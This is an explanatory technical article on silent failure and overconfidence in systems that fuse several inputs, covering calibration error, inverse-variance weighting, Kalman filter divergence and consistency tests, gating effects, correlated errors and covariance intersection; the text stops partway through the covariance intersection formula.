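# Silent failure and overconfidence in AI systems that combine several inputs

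## What it means for combined inputs to fail silently

Many automated systems use more than one source of data. A car may have cameras and radar, an aircraft combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors, and a diagnostic model may use a scan and the patient's notes. Each source is an input channel, which papers on neural networks usually call a modality. Fusion combines several channels into one estimate or answer. The channels often differ in speed as well as type. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that processes about 30 camera frames a second, while its accelerometers and gyroscopes may deliver 1,000 readings in the same time.

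A system can fuse its inputs at several points. *MILES* (2025), a paper on training networks with several inputs, distinguishes early fusion from late fusion. Early fusion joins the features of all channels into one list of numbers before a model processes them. Late fusion runs one model per channel and combines their predictions. Joint fusion lies between the two, merging the channels' internal representations inside a single network. Engineers accept the extra complexity because a second channel usually supplies information the first lacks, and because two imperfect readings together should leave less uncertainty than either one alone. That expected reduction in uncertainty depends on assumptions about the errors, and the reported uncertainty can still shrink when those assumptions fail.

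A silent failure is a wrong output that comes with no error message, warning or drop in reported confidence, though usage varies somewhat. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, contrasts loud failures, such as crashes and timeouts, with silent ones that return the normal success code and pass every health check. *When Shallow Wins* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, defines a silent failure as an incorrect answer with a confidence score of at least 0.65; a lower score itself serves as a warning.

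*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 19 of 36 verifiable AI incidents as silent: no monitoring alert fired, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The count covers AI incidents in general, not only those in systems that combine several inputs, and it omits failures that nobody has noticed.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is a system's reported estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, or how precise it is. A classifier gives a probability, a chatbot may use words, and a navigation system gives a variance (the expected squared error) or its square root, the standard deviation. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about 68% lie within one standard deviation and about 95% within two.

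Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Of all the answers that a calibrated classifier gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level. The most common summary of how far a classifier departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n answers into M groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

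$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the m-th group and |B_m| is the number of answers in it. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example in which a model labels nine inputs as cat, dog or toad. The example uses five groups of equal width. The two lowest are empty, and the other three are as follows.

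| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is the weighted average of the last column, about 0.104. The model is slightly underconfident in the middle group and clearly overconfident in the top one, where it labelled a dog as a toad at 92% confidence. That answer is a silent failure, and the ECE does not identify it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which applies these measures to image and text classifiers, also defines a maximum calibration error for uses where the worst case matters more than the average. This is the largest gap in any group, which is 0.2 in this example.

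The ECE also depends on how many groups the answers are sorted into. Sorting the same nine answers into ten groups instead of five raises it to about 0.18. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. In another of Pavlovic's examples, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that always answers "cat" at 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. Its confidence is the same for the seven right answers and the three wrong ones, so a user cannot tell which to check.

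Averaging can also hide a failure that occurs only under certain conditions. Suppose a vehicle's classifier gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. It gets 855 of 900 right in clear weather and 45 of 100 right in fog. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence and gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though its accuracy in fog is only 45%.

### Noise and bias

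Any reading contains some error, which can be random noise or bias. Random noise varies unpredictably from one reading to the next and has no preferred direction, so averaging reduces it. The average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the noise of a single reading. Averaging does not remove bias, because bias keeps the same direction across readings. If an installer enters a range sensor's mounting position wrongly by 0.8 m and every distance comes out 0.8 m too long, the average of a million distances will also be 0.8 m too long.

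The standard definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), an international body for the science of measurement. In the vocabulary that JCGM (2012) published, a systematic error stays constant or varies in a predictable manner over repeated measurements. Bias can therefore drift, for example with temperature. The same vocabulary defines uncertainty as resting on "the information used", which matters a good deal here. As JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) notes, nobody can include an unrecognised systematic effect in the stated uncertainty, but the effect still adds to the error. A stated deviation therefore covers the errors that somebody knew about. (Metrologists also use "calibration" in another sense, for relating an instrument's indications to known standards. An instrument can go through that procedure and still come with a misleading stated uncertainty.)

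### Inverse-variance weighting and a worked example

The basic method for fusing numerical readings is inverse-variance weighting. Each reading x_i counts in proportion to one over its stated variance σ_i², so that precise sensors count for more:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \hat{\sigma}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}$$

The first formula gives the fused value, and the second gives its stated standard deviation. If the errors are independent, unbiased and as large as stated, no other weighted average has a smaller variance. The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, uses the same kind of weighting for each new measurement.

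Two sensors measure a distance of exactly 10.0 m. Sensor A has an unknown bias of 0.8 m, so it reads 10.8 m, with a stated standard deviation of 0.1 m. Sensor B reads 10.0 m with a stated standard deviation of 0.5 m. The weights are 1/0.1² = 100 for A and 1/0.5² = 4 for B, so A gets 96% of the total. The fused value is (100 × 10.8 + 4 × 10.0)/104, or 10.77 m, and its stated standard deviation is the square root of 1/104, or 0.098 m.

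The fused distance is wrong by 0.77 m, nearly eight times its stated deviation. If the stated deviation were right, an error that large would practically never occur. Sensor B alone would have given the correct distance, with a realistic uncertainty of half a metre.

The disagreement between the sensors does not reveal the problem. The usual test divides the difference between two readings by the standard deviation of that difference and raises a flag if the result exceeds two or three. Here the difference is 0.8 m and its standard deviation is the square root of 0.1² + 0.5², about 0.51 m, so the ratio is about 1.6 and the readings pass. Two sensors working as specified would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. Sensor B is too noisy to expose A's bias, and its weight is too small to correct the fused value.

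The stated deviation of 0.098 m does not reflect the disagreement either, because the second formula uses only the stated variances, not the readings. The fused deviation would be 0.098 m whether B read 10.8 m, in perfect agreement with A, or 20.0 m.

Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, show the effect in simulations with a true value of 1. For consistent readings, the standard formula gave 1.015 with a stated uncertainty of 0.022. When they added a random bias to every reading, the spread grew several times over, but the stated uncertainty was still 0.022. In a third set, they added a single outlier with a small stated uncertainty to the consistent readings. The average moved further from the true value, to 1.166, while the stated uncertainty fell to 0.019.

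Some corrections take the spread into account. The Birge ratio, a common one in physics, multiplies all stated uncertainties by a factor computed from the scatter of the readings. For sensors A and B the factor is 1.57, which raises the fused standard deviation to 0.154 m. The error is then five standard deviations instead of eight, but the fused value is unchanged because a common factor doesn't alter the weights. Trassinelli and Maxton instead treat every stated uncertainty as a lower bound on the real one. On the data with the outlier, their method gave 1.018 with an uncertainty of 0.047, which is close to the true value. When the data are clean, however, the method gives an uncertainty about twice as large as necessary. It also needs enough sound readings to outweigh the bad one, so two sensors are not enough.

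### Three causes

Unmodelled bias causes the failure in the example. Allowing for the bias is simple once somebody suspects it, but suspecting it is difficult. A designer who allowed for an offset of about 0.8 m in sensor A would state its deviation as 0.81 m instead of 0.1 m. The fused value would then be 10.22 m with a deviation of 0.42 m, and the error would lie well inside the stated range.

Even specialists who spend years on a single measurement miss biases. Rinaldi, Middleton and colleagues compared 16 measurements of the gravitational constant in *Bayesian analysis of systematic errors* (2022) and found that 41 of the 120 pairs disagreed by more than three standard deviations. They point out that when systematic errors are present, the most precise measurement may not be the most accurate. Inverse-variance weighting still gives the most precise measurement the most influence.

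An unbiased input can also receive the wrong weight. Suppose both sensors are unbiased and B's actual noise is 0.5 m, but a configuration file lists it as 0.05 m. B now receives 80% of the weight. The fused value has a typical error of 0.40 m, four times that of sensor A alone, but a stated standard deviation of only 0.045 m.

Systems that weight their channels by reported confidence can also fail silently, because a channel's confidence does not necessarily fall when the channel is damaged. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested late fusion on three systems with two channels each. One system predicted a Reddit post's engagement from its text and from data on its author and community. When the text channel failed, weighting by confidence gave an error rate of 0.45, the same as plain averaging. Weights that also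 reflected how far each channel's data had drifted from its checked state reduced the error rate to 0.31. On one of the other systems, no weighting helped once the only competent channel had failed, and the sensible course was to give no answer.

The remaining cause is treating errors as independent when the inputs share them. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which fusing an estimate with a copy of itself halves the stated variance without adding any information.

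### Three families of check

Most tests for these failures compare channels with one another, compare the system's confidence with known outcomes, or follow its behaviour over time.

Agreement between channels is the easiest to check because it requires only the readings themselves, as in the test on sensors A and B. Neural networks can be checked similarly if they have single-channel branches, which each make a prediction from one input alone. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that on four action-recognition datasets, when the answer was wrong, the fused confidence was often lower than that of at least one branch, whereas the branches typically agreed when the answer was right. This lower confidence is a useful warning sign, but it is only a tendency, and it does not appear when the branches agree on a wrong answer.

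The noisier sensor limits how small a bias such a comparison can detect. With a threshold of two standard deviations, and assuming no noise in these readings, A's bias would have to exceed 1.02 m before the test raised a flag. The fused error would by then be ten times the stated standard deviation. With a threshold of three, the figures are 1.53 m and fifteen times. A flag would not show which sensor was at fault, and a bias common to both sensors would never raise one.

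Comparing confidence with known outcomes avoids that last limitation. A tape measure would reveal A's bias regardless of B's reading, and the ECE is the corresponding tool for classifiers. But the comparison needs correct answers, which are usually available only before a system enters service, and it covers only the conditions tested.

Shakhovska and colleagues prove a strong form of this limitation. They construct two models that are identical except that one ignores a particular input and the other gives it a large weight. That input is always zero in the test data, so the models score the same on accuracy, calibration and every other measure based on predictions. When the input became active in a simulation, the second model's accuracy dropped from 0.82 to 0.41. The construction shows that such a pair can exist but does not measure how common the problem is. A sensor that stays inactive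 until conditions deteriorate would be such an input.

Monitoring over time can continue after a system is deployed, when correct answers are scarce, and can detect small biases that a single comparison misses. Over 100 pairs of readings with independent noise, the standard deviation of the average difference between A and B shrinks from 0.51 m to 0.051 m. Averaging does not shrink the bias, so the disagreement grows from 1.6 standard deviations to almost 16. This works only if the true distance stays the same or affects both sensors equally, and if B has no bias of its own.

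For systems without such a direct comparison, a monitor can track changes in the inputs instead. Shakhovska and colleagues combined three signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers: the drift of the inputs, the stability of the model's explanations, and the model's uncertainty. As the error rate of a text classifier for Reddit posts rose from 0.15 in 2019 to 0.35 in 2023, their combined signal rose with it, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On Telegram messages, the correlation was 0.60. Both figures are encouraging but imprecise because they come from only a handful of time periods. This type of monitor measures change from a reference state, so it cannot detect a bias already present in that state.

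## Filter divergence and the first consistency tests (1960s to 1980s)

Rudolf Kalman published the Kalman filter in 1960, and he and Richard Bucy published a continuous-time version in 1961. Earlier theory gave engineers an integral equation that was hard to solve in practice. Kalman and Bucy turned it into a differential equation that a digital computer could solve numerically, according to *Theory and Applications of Kalman Filtering* (1970), from AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research. The filter soon became popular in navigation and guidance, and within a few years its users were reporting that its stated uncertainty could keep shrinking while its error grew.

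### How the filter works

The filter keeps an estimate x̂ and its variance P. For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, it handles each new measurement z in four steps.

1. It predicts the new value x̂⁻ from a model of how the quantity changes. It also raises the variance by Q, the process noise, which is the designer's allowance for changes that the model leaves out: P⁻ = P + Q.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the measurement. The difference is the innovation, ν = z − x̂⁻. Its expected variance is S = P⁻ + R, where R is the variance of the measurement noise.
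3. It computes a gain between 0 and 1: K = P⁻/S.
4. It moves the estimate towards the measurement, x̂ = x̂⁻ + Kν, and lowers the variance, P = (1 − K)P⁻.

Suppose the prediction is 20.0 m with a variance of 4 m², and a sensor with a noise variance of 1 m² reads 23.0 m. Then S is 5 m² and the gain is 0.8. The innovation of 3.0 m moves the estimate to 22.4 m, and the new variance is 0.8 m². If the sensor had read 83.0 m instead, the innovation would have been 63 m, about 28 times its expected standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 m. The estimate would have jumped to 70.4 m, but the new variance would still be 0.8 m². As in inverse-variance weighting, the size of the disagreement doesn't affect the stated variance, because neither ν nor z appears in the formulas for S, K and P.

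The same holds when the filter tracks several quantities at once and P becomes a covariance matrix. An engineer who knows the measurement schedule can compute every future value of P before the first measurement arrives. (The extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear problems with straight-line approximations near the current estimate, is a partial exception. Its covariance depends on where the estimate lies, but still not on whether the innovations are too large.)

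The stated variance therefore follows from the designer's assumptions. It is correct if they hold, and even some wrong assumptions are safe. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, cites a theorem by Andrew Jazwinski that the actual error variance never exceeds the computed one if the designer chooses an initial variance, Q and R at least as large as the true ones. The theorem assumes that the model of the motion is correct and that the remaining errors are random noise, but neither assumption held for the filters that first caused trouble.

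### Divergence

Those filters tracked spacecraft. *Adaptive Filtering* (Jazwinski and Bailie, 1967), a contractor's report for NASA, described a difficulty that users called divergence. Engineers had to simplify the equations of motion for the computers of the time. The simplification mattered little while the orbit was still uncertain. But the tracking measurements were extremely precise, so the stated uncertainty fell quickly until the errors in the model dominated. The estimate then drifted away from the true orbit, and the innovations grew.

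Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues (1968) pointed out in *Suboptimal Filtering* that a wrong model should degrade the older least-squares methods as well as Kalman's. Stanley Schmidt, who wrote this part of the report, suggested that few people had discussed the problem because least-squares programs processed data in batches, and an operator could throw out the old batches when the fit became poor.

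A scalar example, similar to one Schmidt used, shows the mechanism. An engineer assumes that a quantity is constant and sets Q to zero, but the quantity rises by 0.01 at every step. The measurement variance R is 1, and the filter starts from the first measurement. The gain at step k is then 1/k, so the estimate is the average of all readings so far and the stated variance is 1/k.

After 1,000 steps the stated deviation is √(1/1,000), or 0.032. The true value has reached 10, but the average of the readings is close to 5, the true value halfway through the run. The error is about 5, or 158 times the stated deviation. The filter can't recover, because the gain has fallen to 0.001. A typical innovation of 5 moves the estimate by only 0.005, while the true value moves by 0.01, so the error grows by 0.005 at each step.

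Several researchers worked out how large the actual errors become under a wrong model. Hagar's survey names Schlee, Standish and Toda (1967) among them. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived a recursion for the actual error covariance, which an analyst can run beside the one the filter reports, and gave conditions that keep it bounded. In the scalar example, where e is the error and d is the drift per step, the recursion for the average error is simple:

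$$e_k=(1-K_k)\,(e_{k-1}+d)$$

If the gain stays above a fixed level, old errors shrink towards zero and the total remains bounded as long as d does. In the example, the gain approaches zero, so old errors hardly shrink and e grows without limit. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, similarly compared actual and computed variances for filters with wrong noise assumptions.

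Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, distinguished true from apparent divergence. In true divergence the mean-square error grows without limit, as it does here. In apparent divergence the error levels off, but far above the value the filter computes. Apparent divergence may be harder to notice in service because the error stops growing. Fitzgerald also showed that increasing the process noise corrects divergence only in some cases.

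Hagar worked through a case in which constant process noise delays divergence but does not prevent it. Two spacecraft approach each other in orbit, a Doppler radar measures the closing speed, and the filter treats that speed as constant. To a first approximation, the speed is constant only if the line between the craft is level with the local horizontal. At any other fixed angle, it changes at an ever-increasing rate. Without process noise, the computed variance falls to zero as the error grows. With constant process noise, the gain settles at a positive value, but the drift per step keeps growing, so the error eventually grows too.

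### Testing the innovations and the errors

In these examples, the innovations contain evidence of the fault, but the covariance calculation does not use it. Jazwinski and Bailie called the residuals, their word for innovations, the only enduring link between the analysis and the real world. Engineers developed this idea into formal tests of whether a filter is consistent, meaning that its actual errors are as large as its reported covariance implies. By the late 1980s, textbooks on target tracking included such tests. *Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) lists three conditions for a consistent filter: its errors average zero, their covariance equals P, and its innovations are uncorrelated over time, with mean zero and covariance S.

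Two statistics check the sizes. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) compares the innovation with its expected covariance. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) does the same for the error e of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{NIS}=\nu^{\top}S^{-1}\nu,\qquad \mathrm{NEES}=e^{\top}P^{-1}e$$

For a single quantity, the NIS is ν²/S and the NEES is e²/P. If the filter is consistent and the noise is normally distributed, ν/√S is a standard normal variable. Its square follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it has a mean of 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A measurement with m components gives a sum of m such squares, so the NIS has a mean of m. The mean of the NEES is the number of quantities in the filter's state.

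A single NIS value is weak evidence of consistency, so engineers average many. For 100 independent innovations of one component each, the average NIS of a consistent filter lies between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases. A higher average means that the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means that it is too cautious. A high average does not identify the cause, which can be a covariance that is too small or a significant bias (Pavlasek, Walsh and Forbes, 2021, *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation*).

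The drifting constant gives these expected values:

| Step | Error | Stated deviation | Expected NIS | Expected NEES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.032 | 26 | 25,000 |

Both should be 1. By step 1,000, the NIS test detects the fault on almost any single measurement. But at step 100, the error is already five times the filter's stated standard deviation, and a single innovation exceeds the 3.84 limit only about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for a consistent filter. The NIS test detects the fault late because the NIS divides by S, which includes the measurement noise, whereas the NEES divides by the much smaller P.

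The NEES is therefore the more sensitive statistic, but computing it requires the true value. In practice, as Chen and colleagues describe, engineers simulate the system many times, run the filter on each simulated set of measurements and average the results. This tests the filter only against the errors someone put into the simulator, and a bias that nobody has thought of will be missing from both. The NIS needs only the measurements, so engineers can compute it on real data and while the system is in service.

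The third test looks at the order of the innovations. In a correct filter they are white, meaning that no innovation helps to predict a later one. AGARD's textbook proves this for the minimum-variance estimate, and the idea behind the proof is intuitive. If past innovations did help to predict the next, the filter would have left usable information in the earlier measurements, and a better estimate would exist. The usual check multiplies each innovation by the next one and compares the products with the squares:

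$$\hat{\rho}=\frac{\sum_k \nu_k\,\nu_{k+1}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{2}}$$

For N white innovations this correlation stays within about ±2/√N in 95% of cases.

The average of the innovations and the correlation between neighbouring ones can reveal a fault earlier than their size alone. Over steps 51 to 150 of the example, the expected average NIS is 1.27, still inside the limit of 1.30. The correlation between neighbouring innovations is about 0.21, just outside its limit of 0.20. The plain average of the innovations gives the clearest evidence of a fault. It is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, which puts it five standard errors from zero. NIS is slower to reveal a steady drift because squaring the innovations discards their sign.

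### Gated measurements

Most tracking filters pass each measurement through a gate before using it. The gate computes the NIS and discards the measurement if the NIS is above a threshold, which is usually set so that a sound filter's NIS would exceed it 1% or 5% of the time. This protects the estimate from stray readings, but it also alters the statistic used to monitor the filter.

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of the effect. For measurements with two components, the NIS of a consistent filter averages 2. A gate that admits 95% of measurements rejects those with an NIS above 5.99, which lowers the average to 1.685. A 99% gate lowers it to 1.907. The filter is consistent in both cases, but anyone who compares the accepted measurements with the textbook value of 2 will conclude that it is too cautious. The distortion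 is larger if several measurements pass the gate and the tracker keeps the one nearest its prediction. When two measurements pass a 95% gate, the average drops to 0.91.

A person reading a chart might ignore an average of 1.685, but an automatic tuning routine responds by lowering the assumed measurement noise R until the average comes closer to 2. In a simulation of 1,200 runs of 120 steps each, Or tested this with a correct model of a target moving at nearly constant velocity. Tuning towards the textbook value lowered R to 0.797 of its true value, while tuning towards the corrected reference value brought it to 1.042 of its true value. A smaller R means a smaller S, which narrows the gate and makes it reject more good measurements. The filter accepted a measurement in 91.0% of steps when tuned towards the textbook value, compared with 93.9% when tuned towards the corrected one.

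The NEES, which should have been 4, was 4.96 after the naive tuning and 4.40 after the corrected one. The correction thus removed most of the bias in R but did not make the state estimates fully consistent. A gated filter that kept the true R throughout had an NEES of 4.48, so the gate accounts for much of the remaining excess. Position errors were also lower with the corrected tuning, averaging 4.1 against 4.9, but the confidence intervals overlap.

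Gating can also hide divergence. If the drifting constant had a gate at 3.84, the filter would be rejecting at least half of its readings by step 400, and soon nearly all of them. The estimate would freeze while the true value kept changing. The same kind of wrong exclusion has led a lunar lander to discard a correct altitude. No accepted measurement could have an NIS above 3.84, however large the error became, so a monitor that averaged only accepted measurements would miss most of the evidence. The monitor also needs to track the rejection rate. A 95% gate should reject about one measurement in twenty, and a much higher rate is a sign of inconsistency.

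### A bias that leaves the innovations normal

All three tests on the innovations can miss a constant sensor bias. Suppose the quantity really is constant, but the only sensor that observes it reads 0.8 too high. The filter's estimate settles at the true value plus 0.8. Each prediction then contains the same 0.8 error as each measurement, so the error cancels when the filter subtracts one from the other in its second step. The innovations are white, with mean zero and variance S, exactly as they would be for a sound filter observing a quantity that is 0.8 larger.

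After 1,000 readings with R = 1, the stated deviation is again 0.032, and the error is 25 times as large. The expected NIS is 1 throughout, but the expected NEES has reached 641. More readings widen the mismatch because the stated deviation keeps shrinking while the error does not.

Schmidt described a similar limit in orbit determination. An orbit is defined by six adjustable numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and over a short stretch of data they can absorb a bias in the measurements. The bias leaves a lasting offset in the residuals only when there are more kinds of measurement than the six numbers can fit. Schmidt regarded measurement biases as less serious than errors in the equations of motion, because their effect is bounded and tends to shrink as more stations contribute data. That is reasonable if the concern is the size of the error, but less so for a user who relies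 on the stated uncertainty, because a bounded error can still be many times the stated standard deviation.

NIS and NEES can give opposite results for the same filter. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026) simulated a mobile-phone base station that tracks a drone by the echo of a phone's signal. An extended Kalman filter combined the length of the signal's path, its rate of change and the bearing of the echo. The filter was far too cautious by NIS, which averaged 0.55 against an expected 3, but badly overconfident by NEES, which averaged 23.29 against an expected 4.

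The range settings explain a good part of the low NIS. Gating doesn't, because the gate, set at 16, would admit about 99.9% of a sound filter's measurements. The measured path lengths had a steady bias of about −8 m and a random spread of only 2.3 m, while R was set for random noise of 8 m. Once the position estimate had absorbed the bias, the range innovations were much smaller than their predicted size. The bias also accounts for much of the high NEES. A filter treats measurement error as independent noise at every step and averages it away. If the target stood still, 16 readings with an assumed noise of 8 m would bring the stated deviation down to 2 m, but the bias would still be 8 m. Jazwinski's theorem gives no protection here because a generous R covers noise that is larger than expected, but not an error that repeats.

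Gurung and colleagues point out that no value of R corrects both statistics. A larger R lowers the NEES but pushes the NIS further below 3, and a smaller R raises both. They also blame the filter's assumptions of constant velocity and fixed height, but this is less convincing for the flight they describe, because the simulated drone flew straight at a steady 2 m/s and at exactly the 55 m that the filter assumed. The range bias is the better-supported cause, perhaps together with the occasional large bearing errors that they also mention. Without the true positions from the simulator, an engineer would have seen only the low NIS, and the natural response, reducing R, would have made the filter even more overconfident.

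### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for divergence is to add process noise. A positive Q stops P from falling to zero and so keeps the gain up. For the drifting constant, the filter then settles at a fixed distance behind the true value:

| Process noise Q | Gain | Lag | Stated deviation | Lag in stated deviations | Average NIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (at step 1,000) | 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.032 | 158 | 26 |
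| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The second row shows apparent divergence. Its Q of 0.01² matches the true change per step but is too small, because process noise represents changes that go up or down at random and partly cancel, while the drift always goes the same way. The third row is nearly consistent, and its average NIS is so close to 1 that a monitor would need about 1,100 innovations to detect the difference. Only the last row leaves a comfortable margin, but its stated deviation is 0.31, about ten times what 1,000 readings of a true constant would allow.

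Schmidt also noted that keeping the residuals small through compensation can destroy information analysts need after the flight. In live tracking the aim is a usable orbit, but analysts later use unexplained residuals to find out what was wrong with the model.

Jazwinski and Bailie proposed setting Q from the innovations. Their rule takes the square of the latest innovation and subtracts the value expected without process noise. If the result is positive, the filter adds it, suitably scaled, as process noise; otherwise it adds nothing. This was an early form of tuning by NIS, and it gives the covariance the feedback that the standard filter lacks. But the rule overreacts to single innovations. Even in a perfectly sound filter, it would add noise at about 32% of steps, because that share of squared innovations exceeds the expected value. In the drifting example, an innovation of 5 would produce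 a Q of 24, raising the gain to 0.96 and discarding nearly everything learned before. Jazwinski and Bailie accepted that one innovation has little statistical weight and relied on later ones to correct the mistakes. They also suggested an upper limit on Q. Hagar developed a method that estimates the process noise sequentially, and found it particularly effective in simulations of an orbital rendezvous and a solar-electric spacecraft. No such scheme will react to a bias that doesn't show in the innovations.

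A fading-memory filter gives old measurements less and less weight, and a limited-memory filter drops them after a fixed time. Neither requires knowing what is wrong with the model. With a window of W readings, the estimate lags the drifting constant by about 0.005W and has a stated deviation of 1/√W. A window of 100 readings gives a lag of 0.50 and a stated deviation of 0.10, which is still badly overconfident. With 10 readings, the figures are 0.045 and 0.32. The two are about equal, at 0.17, with 34 readings, but choosing that window requires knowing the drift. As with process noise, the drawback is that the filter discards good data along with the bad, so if the model is correct, the filter's error levels off instead of continuing to fall.

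The remaining approach is to estimate the unknown error as part of the state. In the example, the designer would add the rate of drift as a second quantity, and the filter would fit a sloping line to the readings instead of a flat one. After 1,000 steps the stated deviation would be 0.063, twice that of the simple filter, and it would be correct. This is a small loss of precision, but the designer has to know what kind of error to look for. If the drift later speeds up, the new model is wrong too. Schmidt also warned that too many state variables slow the computation and can cause other difficulties.

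For a biased sensor, this approach works only if the measurements can separate the bias from the quantity. A single sensor that reads 0.8 too high measures only their sum, so more readings cannot separate them. Removing the bias requires a measurement that does not share it. Without one, a filter that includes the bias as a state, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.8, will keep reporting a standard deviation of 0.8 for the quantity. Schmidt mentions a variant that accounts for such error sources in the covariance without trying to solve for them. Neither method improves the estimate, but both give a realistic uncertainty if somebody suspected the bias and judged its size correctly.

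## Shared errors and conflicting evidence (1979 to the 2000s)

A filter with one biased sensor has nothing to compare it with, so the obvious step is to add more sensors. These help less when their errors are similar. For example, two thermometers in the same patch of sunlight both read too high, and so does their average. If a fusion rule treats such errors as independent, the calculated precision increases even though the actual precision does not.

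### The variance of a correlated average

Suppose n channels measure the same quantity, each with error variance s², and the errors of any two channels have correlation r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances of its terms. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n²:

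$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{n s^2+n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With ten channels and a correlation of r = 0.5, the variance is 0.55s², but a system that assumes independence reports 0.10s². Its stated standard deviation is 0.32s, while the real one is 0.74s. The ten channels give about as much precision as 1.8 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the real variance never falls below rs², while the stated variance keeps shrinking. With 100 channels, the real variance is about 50 times the stated one, and even a correlation of 0.1 would make it about 11 times as large.

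Comparing the channels with one another does not expose the problem. The shared part of the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, so the difference between two channels has a variance of 2s²(1 − r). At r = 0.5, that is half the variance expected from independent channels. The channels therefore agree better than their specifications suggest, which looks reassuring. An engineer who ignored the specifications and judged the average by the scatter of the ten readings would estimate its variance as 0.05s², one eleventh of the true value. The Birge ratio would not correct this, because the readings scatter less than expected.

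Classifiers have the same problem. Suppose a pedestrian is as likely to be present as absent, and two channels each put the probability that one is present at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the channels' errors are independent given the true answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If the second channel only repeats the first channel's evidence, for example because both networks read the same camera image, the correct probability is still 90%. A system that multiplies the odds anyway will report 98.8%, which implies about 12 errors in 1,000 such cases, but there will be about 100. A third copy of the same evidence would raise the reported probability to 99.9%.

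### Double counting

Channels can share errors even when their sensors have nothing in common. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, name three sources of correlation. Sensors may interfere with each other. Two trackers may follow the same moving target, so that an unexpected turn throws both off in the same direction. Or the trackers may have exchanged information earlier. Gammelli and colleagues add that reusing an old map can bring the same evidence into the estimate again.

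Wrongly assuming that errors are independent is particularly dangerous when systems exchange information, because the mistake compounds. Suppose two robots each estimate the same position with an independent error variance of 1 m². After they swap and average their estimates, both correctly report a variance of 0.5 m². If they swap again without taking new readings and still assume independence, each fuses the shared average with a copy of itself and reports 0.25 m². After ten rounds, the reported standard deviation is about 3 cm, while the real one is still 71 cm.

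Forsling and colleagues simulated a less extreme case in which a car and a truck track a van approaching a junction. They exchange their estimates of the van's track and fuse them as if they were independent. This works fairly well at first, but as the double counting builds up, the car's filter becomes overconfident and gives new measurements too little weight, so its estimate overshoots when the van turns left. This is the same failure as the divergence of the 1960s, except that the excess confidence comes from the other vehicle.

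In principle, a system can account for shared errors by recording every correlation between estimates and including it in the fusion formula. But nobody can keep such a record for long in a network where many vehicles and roadside stations pass estimates along.

### Covariance intersection

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a rule that does not need the correlation. Covariance intersection combines two estimates x̂₁ and x̂₂, with covariances P₁ and P₂, as follows:

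$$P^{-1}=\omega P_1^{-1}+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1},\qquad \hat{x}=P\left(\omega P_1^{-1}\hat{x}_1+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1}\hat{x}_2\right)$$

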